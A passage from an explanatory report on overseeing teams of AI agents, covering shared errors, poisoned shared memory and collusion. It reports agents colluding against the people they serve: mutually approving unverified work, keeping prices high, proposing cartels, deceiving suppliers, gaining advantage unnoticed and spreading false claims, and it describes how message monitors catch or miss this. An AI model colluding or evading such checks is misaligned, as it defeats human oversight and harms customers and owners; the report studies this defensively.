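where independent models score 0 and identical, fully confident ones score 1. Suppose two models each give the right answer 80% of the time on questions with four options. If they were independent, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or 65% of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.15/0.35, or about 0.4. The full measure, CAPA, also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

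Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, using two collections of difficult questions. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The researchers also had nine models judge 39 others' written answers to questions from one of the collections, MMLU-Pro. The judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice version the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

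Later research found that newer models' errors are strongly correlated too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. By the same measure, the human annotators were equivalent to 5.8. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Established methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

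These results make it risky to ask a person for help only when the agents disagree. The nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong about 29 of them. Skipping human review whenever they agreed would have avoided almost a third of the reviews but missed those 29 errors. If the models had made errors independently, unanimous errors would have been extremely rare. People also disagree about some of the items, so a few of the 29 may be matters of opinion.

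Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Because their errors had a correlation of 0.56, the three models provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as strongly correlated among leading models from different companies as among several models from Google.

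Asking the same model many times has a similar limit. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates. Repeated answers from one model varied almost independently around their average, so combining them removes random errors. But that average was often wrong, and other models tended to be wrong in the same direction. Pooling estimates from 15 models with unrelated biases would reduce the bias almost fourfold, but in one test pooling did not reduce it at all.

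The correlation between models' errors also depends heavily on the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that Claude's and Gemini's errors are nearly unrelated across 62 tasks (r = 0.12), while those of several other models are very highly correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Claude's and Gemini's forecasting errors have a correlation of 0.74, and *CogGym* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tend to struggle with the same psychology experiments. These studies used different model versions and measures, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A company that relies on two models to check each other should measure how often both make the same mistakes on the company's own work.

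### When every agent reads the same thing

Even very different models will probably make the same mistake if they all trust the same wrong document. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) inserted false statements into questions that require facts from several documents. In one condition, every agent that received the shared input saw the false statement, and in the other, only one agent did. The study used three Qwen models and six team designs.

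When all the agents received a false statement in their shared input, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent saw it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. Using a better model gave little protection in these tests. The largest model was the most accurate on questions without the false statement, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the statement was in the shared input.

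Agents that share a memory can also mistake copies of a claim for independent evidence. Suppose one agent writes that a supplier has closed. Another reads the entry, rewords it and saves the new version as a separate entry. A third agent then finds two entries that seem to confirm each other, though both come from one observation.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, studied teams of six agents that shared a memory in invented scenarios. When the memory contained a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, an agent answering questions from the memory repeated the claim 97% to 99% of the time. This is hardly surprising, since that agent had no other source, but an agent that relies on a shared map or memory instead of making its own observations is in much the same position.

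The researchers also tested rules for deciding which claims to admit:

| Rule for admitting a claim | False claims admitted | True claims admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent sources, after removing near-copies | 12–31% | 5–13% |
| A current, authoritative source and no contradiction | 12–16% | 13–48% |

The ranges cover four models. Requiring two sources kept out most false claims but rejected an even larger share of true ones, which removes much of the reason to have a shared memory. Requiring an authoritative source worked better, but a false claim wrongly labelled as authoritative can still get in. No rule available to a real team reliably rejected all three of exact copies, rewordings, and rewordings labelled as authoritative.

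Somebody could also plant a false entry in the memory, and every agent that reads it might then act on it. A company therefore needs to control who can write to the memory as well as who can read it.

### How one agent's error reaches the others

Agents may also pick up errors from one another's messages. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) reports that nearly all the agents it tested were prone to adopting a group's false memory of a checkable fact, especially in ambiguous or specialised subjects.

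The structure of the team affects how far an error spreads, but two large experiments rank the structures differently. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) put one faulty agent into each of six existing team systems, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) dropped, delayed or altered messages between unmodified agents, in more than 29,000 runs.

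| Structure | Points lost with one faulty agent (Huang and colleagues) | Success rate with faulty messages (Zhou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, where each agent passes work to the next | 23.7 | 3.3% |
| Flat, where agents work as equals | 10.5 | 53.0% |
| Hierarchy, with an agent in charge | 5.5 | 3.2% |

The hierarchy did best in one experiment and worst in the other. Huang and colleagues attribute its success to a higher-level agent that saw several versions of an answer and could reject the bad one. In Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy, damage to the message that carried evidence to the deciding agent usually made the run fail, while the flat team could often get the evidence another way. Nearly all of the flat team's advantage came from faults in that final handover. Changing to a flat team fixed 19% to 27% of failed runs, while changing the model fixed less than 5%. The name of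 the structure therefore seems to matter less than whether the deciding agent has another way to get the evidence.

When a message arrived incomplete, 76% of the resulting failures gave no immediate warning, compared with 21% across all the faults. Suppose an agent reports, "The checkout passed its tests. I skipped the payment tests," but the second sentence is lost. The agent that receives the report reads a clear, grammatical message and approves the checkout.

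A supervisor who notices a problem may look for the cause in the wrong place. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) finds a median of five steps between an error and its first visible symptom in 95 failed runs. In the common path it describes, an agent forms a false belief and sends it to another agent, and somebody acts on it. In 90% of the failed runs of Magentic-One, an orchestrated system, the record contained evidence against the error, but the agents had not used it.

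Errors are most dangerous when they start with the agent that manages the team. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), these errors spread much further than errors that start with a worker. A person who has time to check only one thing is therefore probably better off checking the managing agent's plan than any one worker's output.

### What independence costs

Teams can reduce shared errors by making their agents more independent, but independence gives up some of the work that coordination saves.

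| Remedy | Shared mistakes it can catch | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | A wrong document, map or memory entry | Agents repeat some of one another's reading or exploring |
| Different models | Weaknesses peculiar to one model | Some accuracy, and lessons that transfer easily |
| Checks against outside facts | Any mistake the check covers | Time to build and run the checks |
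| Judgement before discussion | Conclusions copied from another agent | Early help, and time spent waiting for every answer |

Agents can gather separate evidence without every agent checking everything. Suppose one of the 60 robots reports a blocked corridor. If all the others have to see for themselves, the warning saves no trips. If one other robot goes to confirm the report first, the remaining 58 still avoid the trip. This second check catches a one-off error by the first robot, but not an error caused by a weakness that both robots' cameras share.

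Yu and colleagues tried a similar compromise with documents, on questions without planted errors. They gave extra evidence to one well-chosen agent, which took 55% to 60% as much computing as giving it to every agent. Accuracy was two percentage points lower with one model, four points higher with another, and more than two points lower with the third.

Adding different models to a panel can provide more independent opinions but make the majority vote less accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models were barely correlated with those of small open models (r = 0.07). Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent opinions from 1.9 to 3.8. On one set of questions, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok alone. On another set, where the leading models were only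 slightly better than the small ones, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Diversity seems to help most when it doesn't require adding much weaker models.

Writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made writing them much cheaper. However, a mixed team can't share corrections as easily. In the doorway example, one demonstration was enough for all 60 robots. If the robots ran on three models that couldn't learn from one another's demonstrations, the person would have to give three demonstrations.

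Checks against outside facts are the most dependable remedy, because a sensor reading, a bank record or a proof checker doesn't depend on what the agents believe. But these checks catch only the mistakes they cover. A program that fails on 419 of a million tests has a 92% chance of passing 200 random ones, which helps explain how the circle mistake survived. And if the agent that writes a program also writes its tests, it can put the same misunderstanding into both.

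In judgement before discussion, each agent records its answer and reasons before seeing the others'. Every agent then has to do the full work itself, and none can warn the others about a dead end. The loss in quality may be small, since *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) notes that debate doesn't consistently beat a vote on separate answers. But answering separately doesn't prevent shared mistakes if the agents use the same model or rely on the same wrong document.

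Teams can also encourage disagreement. Huang and colleagues told agents to challenge the messages they received and added an inspector to correct the messages. In two of the more vulnerable systems, this recovered up to 96.4% of the performance lost to a faulty agent. But the researchers had inserted the errors artificially, and an inspector that runs on the same model as the other agents may be much worse at finding the mistakes the model makes naturally.

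A person's independent judgement is valuable for the same reason, and agents that consult one another use less of it. Suppose the 60 agents have 60 requests an hour and settle half of them among themselves. Five supervisors then miss about 0.1 requests an hour instead of 2.2, as in the earlier example. But if the agents settle more than 7% of their 30 requests wrongly, they add over 2.1 errors an hour, which outweighs the improvement. A wrong answer may also be worse than a missed request, because an agent that can't reach a supervisor may stop safely, while one that has accepted a wrong answer carries on.

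Supervisors can look for such errors by reviewing a random sample of the requests that agents settled, including those on which every agent agreed. Three two-minute reviews an hour would take six of the 60 minutes saved. At an error rate of 7%, supervisors would find about one error every five hours.

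## Can coordinating agents act together against the people they serve?

Agents collude when they cooperate at the expense of the people they work for or of third parties. Suppose one agent prepares a company's invoices and another checks them. They are colluding if each approves whatever the other sends because both earn rewards for finished invoices, at the company's expense. If both misread a discount clause while trying to do their jobs, they have made a shared mistake, and if the checker passes on a new price list, they are cooperating usefully.

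Sometimes coordination benefits the agents' owners and harms other people, as when two shops' pricing agents keep prices high. Similar prices don't prove collusion, since both shops may have raised prices when their supplier did. Economists call it tacit collusion when each seller keeps its price high because it expects the other to retaliate against a cut, even if they have never discussed it.

Researchers who study pricing software often define collusion more broadly. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) counts any case in which learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without anybody designing them to. Collusion in this sense is easier to measure, but it can include software that merely sets prices badly.

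### When an agent's approval means nothing

When agents collude, supervisors can no longer rely on one agent's report to check another's. Suppose the 60 agents from the earlier example work in pairs, check each other's work and finish 600 jobs a day, of which 30 are faulty. Partners that check properly send 27 of the faulty jobs to a supervisor and miss three. If every pair accepts everything, all 30 get through. The agents then appear to need less oversight because supervisors receive 27 fewer requests, even though ten times as many faulty jobs get through.

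Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested how hard it is to end collusion between agents. Pairs of agents had to verify each other's work under a rule they couldn't satisfy, while a reward favoured acceptance. Once pairs had begun to accept unverified work, they continued even after learning that the reward had stopped, and adding a penalty had no significant effect.

When one agent was replaced and there was no reward, the new agent never accepted unverified work, but the remaining agent still did. With the reward, the collusion started again, even when the new agent ran on a different model. Erasing the agents' memory ended the collusion every time, but a company that did this would also lose what the agents had learned about the job.

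Repairing the original fault worked better. The agents then immediately rejected faulty work as reliably as new agents did. The experiment therefore partly measures what agents do when they are given a check they cannot perform. A company should make sure its agents can carry out a check before relying on their approvals.

### How high prices can last without an agreement

Pricing is the best-studied case of collusion, and a small example shows how it can work without any messages. Suppose two sellers offer similar products that cost them 1.00 each to supply. In the formula Fish and colleagues use, the first seller's daily sales are

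q₁ = 100w₁ / (1 + w₁ + w₂), where w = e^(4(2 − p))

Here p is a seller's price, w measures how attractive that price makes the product, and the 1 represents the option of buying nothing. If both sellers charge 1.47, neither can earn more by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. Their combined profit is highest when both charge 1.92.

| First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's daily profit | Second seller's daily profit |
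|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

The first seller can gain 7.4 in a day by cutting its price from the high level to 1.66. But if the second responds by charging 1.47 for a day and the first has to match it, the first loses 11.5 that day compared with leaving its price alone, which is more than it gained. Neither seller has to propose anything, as long as each expects the other to respond. At the high price, customers pay 31% more than at the competitive price and buy 73 units a day instead of 94.

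The sellers also have to expect further dealings. On a final day that both know about, nobody can retaliate, so both cut their prices. Holding back on the day before then achieves nothing either, and the same reasoning removes the high price from every earlier day. If the end is uncertain, let δ be the chance that there will be another day. When a cut brings competitive prices for good, its expected cost is

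11.5(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 11.5δ/(1 − δ)

This exceeds the gain of 7.4 whenever δ is above about 39%.

Sellers also have to be able to see each other's prices. If the second seller takes three days to notice the cut, the first gains 22.2, and the second has to retaliate for two days to cancel that gain. Software that checks a rival's prices every few minutes removes most of this delay.

### Pricing agents in experiments

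Programs can learn to collude by trial and error. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied competing pricing programs that used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much each choice will earn. Without communicating, the programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. They punished a price cut for a limited time, then gradually returned to high prices. Fish and colleagues point out, though, that these programs need long and costly training and that a competitor can easily exploit them.

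Language models don't need that training. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents compete over 300 rounds. Each agent received recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and neither was given the demand formula or told that its rival was an AI.

All the agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit. One version added an instruction not to undermine profitability, and another added a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Both versions produced prices above the competitive level in 21 runs each. The first brought combined profits close to the maximum, while the second led to an average price of about 1.69. Agents with the first version also knew that lower prices sell more, and said so every time the researchers asked. The reminder therefore changed the agents' behaviour without giving them new information,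 so a seller could easily cause high prices unintentionally through the wording of its instructions.

The result arose partly because the agents were trying to avoid a price war. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, its next price rose by 0.039 on average. A sentence about undercutting the rival lowered the price by 0.038.

However, the retaliation they measured was mild. Under the first version, when a rival's price fell by 0.10, the agent's next price fell by only about 0.01. At that rate, a cut from 1.92 to 1.66 would lower the rival's next price by less than 0.03, far too little to make the cut unprofitable. The agents may have responded more strongly to large cuts, but they may also have kept prices high to avoid a price war that their rival would never have started. When agents with different instructions competed, the one with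 the reminder charged less and earned more.

Newer models can still keep prices high. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, and profits were also about halfway between the competitive level and the maximum. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found the same sensitivity to instructions with DeepSeek-V3.1, although prices were less extreme than with GPT-4.

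Garra also tested three remedies. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Making the agents pay expected damages brought prices close to that level, and adding a seller that set its prices at random lowered them the most. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), by contrast, an instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices below the competitive level and almost down to cost, so customers gain but the agents' owners earn almost nothing. The effect of a warning seems to depend heavily on the model and the wording.

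A supervisor can't rely on the agents' explanations to detect collusion. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models and found that one whose stated reasoning matched its decisions unusually well still kept prices above the competitive level.

### Agents that can make a deal

In 2026, the AI-testing company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year. The agents could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, which was $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50, according to TechCrunch's account as quoted by Reece (2026). When the others agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol cut its own price to $2.14. If customers see the drinks as identical, such a deal is fragile because a seller can take most of the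 sales by charging one cent less.

Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. Opus 5.5 also faced different rivals, neither of which colluded, so the new model may not explain the whole change. Still, tests of one version are weak evidence about the next. All three newer models avoided cartels but deceived their suppliers.

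### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market concerns older software. German petrol stations gained wide access to pricing algorithms in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) didn't know which stations used the algorithms, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how stations set prices. A station might adopt the software because of something that also affects its profits, such as a new manager. To reduce this problem, the researchers based their estimates on adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters.

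In a 2020 draft of the study, Assad and colleagues estimated that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only where a station had competitors. In areas with two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted it and rose by 28% when both did.

If the software only helped stations predict demand, a station without competitors should have gained as well. Weaker competition is therefore the more likely explanation. But the researchers inferred adoption from prices and didn't see how the programs made decisions, so they can't establish that the stations punished each other's price cuts. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, discuss another possibility, that rivals coordinate through software they buy from the same supplier.

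### Collusion inside a team

Collusion is harder to recognise among agents in a team than among competing sellers, because teammates are supposed to cooperate. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested teams that had to divide up software jobs, schedule meetings, or move patients and supplies between hospitals. The researchers gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with those from the same task without one.

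They measured collusion in both actions and words. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. Then

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair

If the two agents could each have earned one more point and the others could have earned four more on average, the pair's advantage is 3. A language model separately scored the messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. Its scores agreed with the consensus of human raters about as well as an individual rater's did.

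The two agents weren't told to collude. With a private channel, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested, which is weak evidence of an effect because about half would show a rise by chance if the channel made no difference. The average rise wasn't statistically significant. The score for messages did rise significantly, by about half a point, but some of that may reflect ordinary teamwork. For example, Nakamura and colleagues quote a private message that includes the line "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!"

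When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, the pair's advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and message scores rose by at least a point in 15 models. These results measure how well agents collude on request, so they don't show how often agents would choose to collude.

Agents also often planned to collude and then chose harmless actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". The researchers don't report what share of plans the agents carried out, but models whose messages became more collusive didn't gain a larger advantage. Pairs running on Kimi K2 gained little even when they could choose first, because they overlooked better options. A monitor that reads only messages would therefore flag plans that have no effect, and one that checks only actions would miss failed attempts.

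An agent's role affected how much harm it could do. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in charge of supplies achieved their goals more reliably than pairs of department agents. When such a pair had orders to help itself without attracting attention, it usually gained an advantage while the whole team performed about as well as before, so a manager who looked only at the team's total output would have missed the pair's gain.

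Checks reduced collusion considerably in two tests. In the first, a monitor read the agents' private messages and reported suspicious ones to the whole team, which cut the colluding pair's average advantage from 3.8 to 0.4. But the monitor was told to flag any private agreement about who does which job, so in ordinary use it could send people many false alarms. In the second, colluding agents spread a false claim about when a colleague was available. Other agents believed it in 8 of 40 cases, and in none once they could see the true record. Agents may also communicate covertly or protect one another from correction, so the absence of suspicious messages doesn't rule out collusion.

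### Would many different agents collude?

More capable agents might collude more effectively, which could defeat plans to have AI systems supervise one another. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler (2025) argues that designers can avoid this without trusting any single system. Several systems would propose answers, others would look for faults, and people would decide. The table lists the conditions that Drexler thinks help or hinder collusion and compares them with those in a typical team of programming agents.

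| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Typical programming team |
|---|---|---|
| Few agents | Many agents | Three to five agents |
| The plan survives if some refuse | One refusal defeats the plan | Depends on the plan |
| Similar agents | Different histories and goals | Often one model and one goal |
| Free communication | Restricted communication | Agents message one another |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that are hard to observe | Many jobs on a shared list |
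| Agents know all this about one another | Agents lack this knowledge | Often a shared plan or memory |

Suppose 20 reviewers each have a one-in-five chance of reporting a scheme that needs all of them to stay silent. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. If they are copies that always decide alike, that chance is 80%. Drexler's argument therefore depends on how different the reviewers are, and even models from different companies often share weaknesses.

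One objection is that highly capable agents might find a way to cooperate that their designers overlooked, if they would all gain from it. Separate goals prevent this only if the agents can't all benefit from the same deception. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats collusion as one of the main ways groups of AI agents can fail, along with conflict and poor coordination. It also warns that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group.

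Current experiments partly support both sides. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, differences between the agents weakened tacit collusion. But in Cahyono's experiment, a new agent running on a different model joined the collusion when the reward favoured it. Diversity seems to help, but it can't be relied on when every agent gains from the same bad behaviour. None of these experiments tests agents as capable as those Drexler has in mind.

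Most conditions that hinder collusion also hinder coordination, since agents that can't talk freely or share a memory can't warn one another of problems either. A company could still let the agents that do the work coordinate, and keep a few reviewers separate from them, with no shared memory or reward.

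## How can one test whether coordination has reduced the need for oversight?

Keeping a few reviewers separate from the agents they check takes human time, as do most other protections against surges, shared mistakes and collusion. Coordination reduces the need for oversight only if it saves people more time than they spend on these protections.

### A balance sheet

To compare the two, run the same agents with and without coordination, hold both to the same safety standard, and express every difference in human minutes per hour of operation:

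net saving = Q − (S + R + J + A + K)

- Q is the time saved on answering requests, approving actions and taking over.
- S is the time people spend setting up coordination, spread over the hours it is in use.
- R is the time spent repairing it, for example by correcting a shared map or freeing agents that are waiting for one another.
- J is the extra time needed to review joint results. It is negative if one combined result is quicker to check than several separate ones.
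- A is the time spent auditing what the agents settle among themselves, including checks for collusion.
- K is the extra paid time of people who stand by for requests and surges, including their drills.

In the 60-agent example, coordination halves the requests from 60 an hour to 30, so Q is 60 minutes. If setup takes 200 hours of work and the arrangement lasts 2,000 hours, S is 6 minutes. If repairs take another 8 minutes an hour, extra review 10 and audits 6, the total is 30 minutes, which is half of the saving before counting any standby time.

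### Staffing the 60 agents

Suppose the company allows fewer than 1% of requests to arrive when no supervisor is free. With separate agents, the offered load is 2. Six supervisors would miss 1.2% of requests and seven would miss 0.3%, so the company needs seven. With coordinated agents, the load is 1. Four would miss 1.5% and five would miss 0.3%, so it needs five.

Seven people who between them spend 120 minutes an hour on requests are on standby for the other 300. Five people who between them spend 60 minutes an hour on requests are on standby for 240. Standby time falls by 60 minutes an hour, so K is −60 and the net saving is 60 − (30 − 60) = 90 minutes an hour.

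Now suppose coordination also causes a surge in requests. For one hour a month, a wrong entry in the shared plan makes every agent ask for help once every 12 minutes, and the load rises to 10. Seventeen supervisors would miss 1.3% of requests during that hour, so the company needs 18. If it can't predict the surge and keeps all 18 on duty, K rises to 720 and the net saving turns into a net loss of 690 minutes an hour.

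This result depends on the period the 1% limit covers. If it covers the whole month, six supervisors are enough because, although they miss 48% of requests during the surge, they miss only 0.7% of the month's total. The company should choose the period before the test, since it could otherwise pick whichever one gives the result it wants.

The number of people on duty also depends on how long agents can wait and who else can help:

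| During the surge | Supervisors on duty | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Every request needs an immediate answer | 18 | Nearly all of them are idle at other times |
| Half of the requests can be postponed | 11 | 150 requests to answer afterwards |
| Every agent can wait safely for 5 minutes | 12 | Short delays |
| Every agent can wait safely for 10 minutes | 11 | Longer delays |
| Every agent can stop safely until somebody is free | 5 | About half of the agents stand still |
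| 13 more people are on call and arrive within 10 minutes | 5 | Up to 28 missed requests before they arrive, and on-call pay |

Agents working separately needed seven supervisors, so coordination reduces the number on duty only in the last two rows. Combining those two works better than either alone. If agents can safely wait 10 minutes, five supervisors can start on the queue, and the people on call can clear it before most agents have waited more than about five minutes. If an hour on call costs the company as much as six minutes of work, K is 18 and the net saving is 12 minutes an hour.

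In this example, a safe way to wait therefore matters more than the number of supervisors. But stopping has to be safe for everybody, and some of the cars that waited for answers during the San Francisco blackout were in the way of ambulances and buses.

All of this assumes that separate agents would have no surge. But a power cut would affect them too, and a company that has to be staffed for one needs 18 people with or without coordination. K should therefore include only the standby time that coordination adds or removes.

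Standby staff can do other work if they can drop it within seconds, but they also need practice. Mitchell and colleagues cite what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in 1983, called an irony of automation: as an automated system becomes more capable, its operators' skills and awareness fade, so they are less prepared when they have to step in. People who handle a surge once a month may therefore take longer than the two minutes per request assumed here. If each request took them three minutes, the load would be 15, and 18 supervisors would miss about 9% of requests.

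### A fair experiment

A company could run the same agents on the same kinds of task, with the same models, tools and computing budget, and randomly choose the weeks in which they coordinate. It should clear the shared memory between conditions, since agents might otherwise keep using what they learned together. The same supervisors should work under both conditions and share requests in the same way. Only coordination should differ between the conditions. In the experiment with 24 search robots, two things changed at once, so nobody could tell which had helped.

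To find out how much oversight the agents need, the company has to try several levels of supervisor staffing in each condition and find the lowest that meets the safety standard. Timing the supervisors only measures how much oversight the agents receive. Some of the staffing levels will be too low, so the company should do the risky part of the testing in simulation.

The experimenters also need to know which results are wrong. They can plant errors in one agent's work, in a message between agents and in the shared state, then count how many get through. Separate agents have no shared state, so for a fair comparison the experimenters can give one of them the same wrong document and see whether the error spreads. Supervisors shouldn't know which errors are planted, and the people who judge the final results shouldn't know whether the agents coordinated.

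A test should also count supervisors' mistakes. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. If the test counted only the minutes the worker spent responding, the incident would have looked like successful oversight.

Each condition should also include rare common-cause events, such as a lost network connection or a blackout, at unannounced times. Some should affect only the shared state, and others should affect every agent whether or not it coordinates. Without these events, the experiment would show how much coordination reduces the everyday need for oversight but miss the surges in that need.

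The main outcome to measure is human minutes per correct result, including the time of people outside the company. Suppose separate agents produce 24 correct results an hour with seven supervisors. That is 420 minutes of paid time, or 17.5 minutes per result. Suppose coordinated agents make half as many requests for help and need five supervisors plus 30 minutes of other human time, for a total of 330 minutes. If they produce only 18 correct results an hour, each result takes 18.3 minutes, and the company is slightly worse off.

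### Why not count requests?

The average number of requests per agent is easy to measure, but it doesn't show when requests arrive, how long they take or whether the agents should have made more of them. A company can halve the average by telling its agents to ask only when they are very unsure. Agents that are all confident in the same mistake also make few requests.

California had a similar problem with its reports on disengagements, the times when a self-driving car's automation is switched off during a test. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles dropped these reports because they gave no meaningful insight into safety, according to the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 rules. The count included precautionary and routine interventions, so a careful company could look worse than a careless one. Companies must now report cases in which a test driver takes over because the system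 has failed.

### How many trials does a rare failure need?

If a failure happens with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the company needs enough trials without a failure to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

A test needs about 3,000 jobs without a serious error to show that fewer than one job in 1,000 goes seriously wrong. Comparing the rates of serious error with and without coordination takes far more jobs. If coordination doubles the rate from one job in 2,000 to one in 1,000, an experiment needs about 47,000 jobs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At 600 jobs a day, each condition would take about 11 weeks.

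Testing with planted errors is much quicker. If coordination raises the share that gets through from 5% to 10%, about 430 planted errors in each condition give the same 80% chance of detecting the increase. But the result depends on which errors are planted, and the people who plant them may choose faults they already know how to catch.

Even 47,000 jobs may be too few, because jobs that depend on one shared plan aren't independent trials. One wrong entry in that plan might make 40 jobs fail, which is statistically closer to one failure than to 40. By the formula for correlated checkers, 60 agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 provide about as much evidence as nine independent agents.

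Surges are rarer still. To show that fewer than one surge in 20 overwhelms the staff, the company needs to see them handle about 60 surges successfully. That would take five years at one surge a month but seven months with two unannounced drills a week, so the experiment has to create surges instead of waiting for them.

### Design choices and what they cost

A company can reduce the damage from a shared failure by limiting how many agents share one state. Suppose the 60 agents form six groups of ten, each with its own map and plan. A wrong entry then causes a surge in one group while the other five behave normally. The total load rises to 2.5 instead of 10, and seven supervisors are just enough, compared with 18.

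Agents in smaller groups also learn less from one another. In the doorway example, a person would have to give six demonstrations instead of one, which is still far fewer than 60. Other savings may shrink more, because an agent can't warn the 50 agents outside its group about a blocked corridor. The limit doesn't protect against a blackout that affects all six groups.

Staged updates work in a similar way over time. The company gives a new policy or map to one group first, and the others get it only if nothing goes wrong. If a faulty update makes each agent fail once every 20 hours on average, a group of ten has a 39% chance of revealing the fault within an hour and a 95% chance within six hours. A six-hour delay is reasonable for an update that helps agents get through doorways, but too long for a warning about a blackout. Urgent warnings could go to every agent at once and expire soon afterward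 unless somebody renews them. This limits the harm from an outdated warning but adds to that person's work.

Alarms on sudden rises in requests give supervisors time to react. The coordinated agents make about five requests every 10 minutes. An alarm set at 15 requests in 10 minutes would go off by chance about once a month, but in the surge, when five requests arrive every minute, it would go off within three minutes. A lower threshold would trigger the alarm perhaps a minute sooner and cause many more false alarms. An unusually quiet hour should raise an alarm too, since it may mean that the agents are all making the same mistake or can't reach anybody.

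Once the alarm sounds, it helps if supervisors can split the team, so that each agent ignores the shared plan and works from its own sensors or documents. This requires agents that can work alone, and building and testing them costs money. Splitting the team also brings back the requests that coordination had prevented. With a load of 2 again, the five supervisors would miss 3.7% of requests instead of 0.3%. That is much better than the 56% they would miss in the surge but still above the limit, so the company should split the team only until somebody has corrected the plan.

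To catch mistakes that raise no alarm, a person, or an agent on a different model with no access to the shared memory, can independently redo a random sample of the work. Reviewers should reach their own answer before seeing the agents', because people who see an AI system's decision first are more likely to agree with it, as Mitchell and colleagues note. Showing that fewer than 1% of the agents' settled requests are wrong takes 300 reviews with no errors found, or 100 hours at three reviews an hour. If the company changes the model or the shared memory every week, it may never complete enough reviews of any one version.

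### What the law requires

Legislators could regulate the number of supervisors, how fast they respond, or what agents do when nobody answers. Current rules for driverless vehicles mostly regulate the last two.

Germany's road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909, last amended May 2026), requires driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. The vehicle must be able to drive without permanent monitoring. If it reaches its limits or loses its radio link, it must stop in the safest place possible and turn on its hazard lights. The sections on driverless vehicles do not specify how many vehicles one supervisor may oversee.

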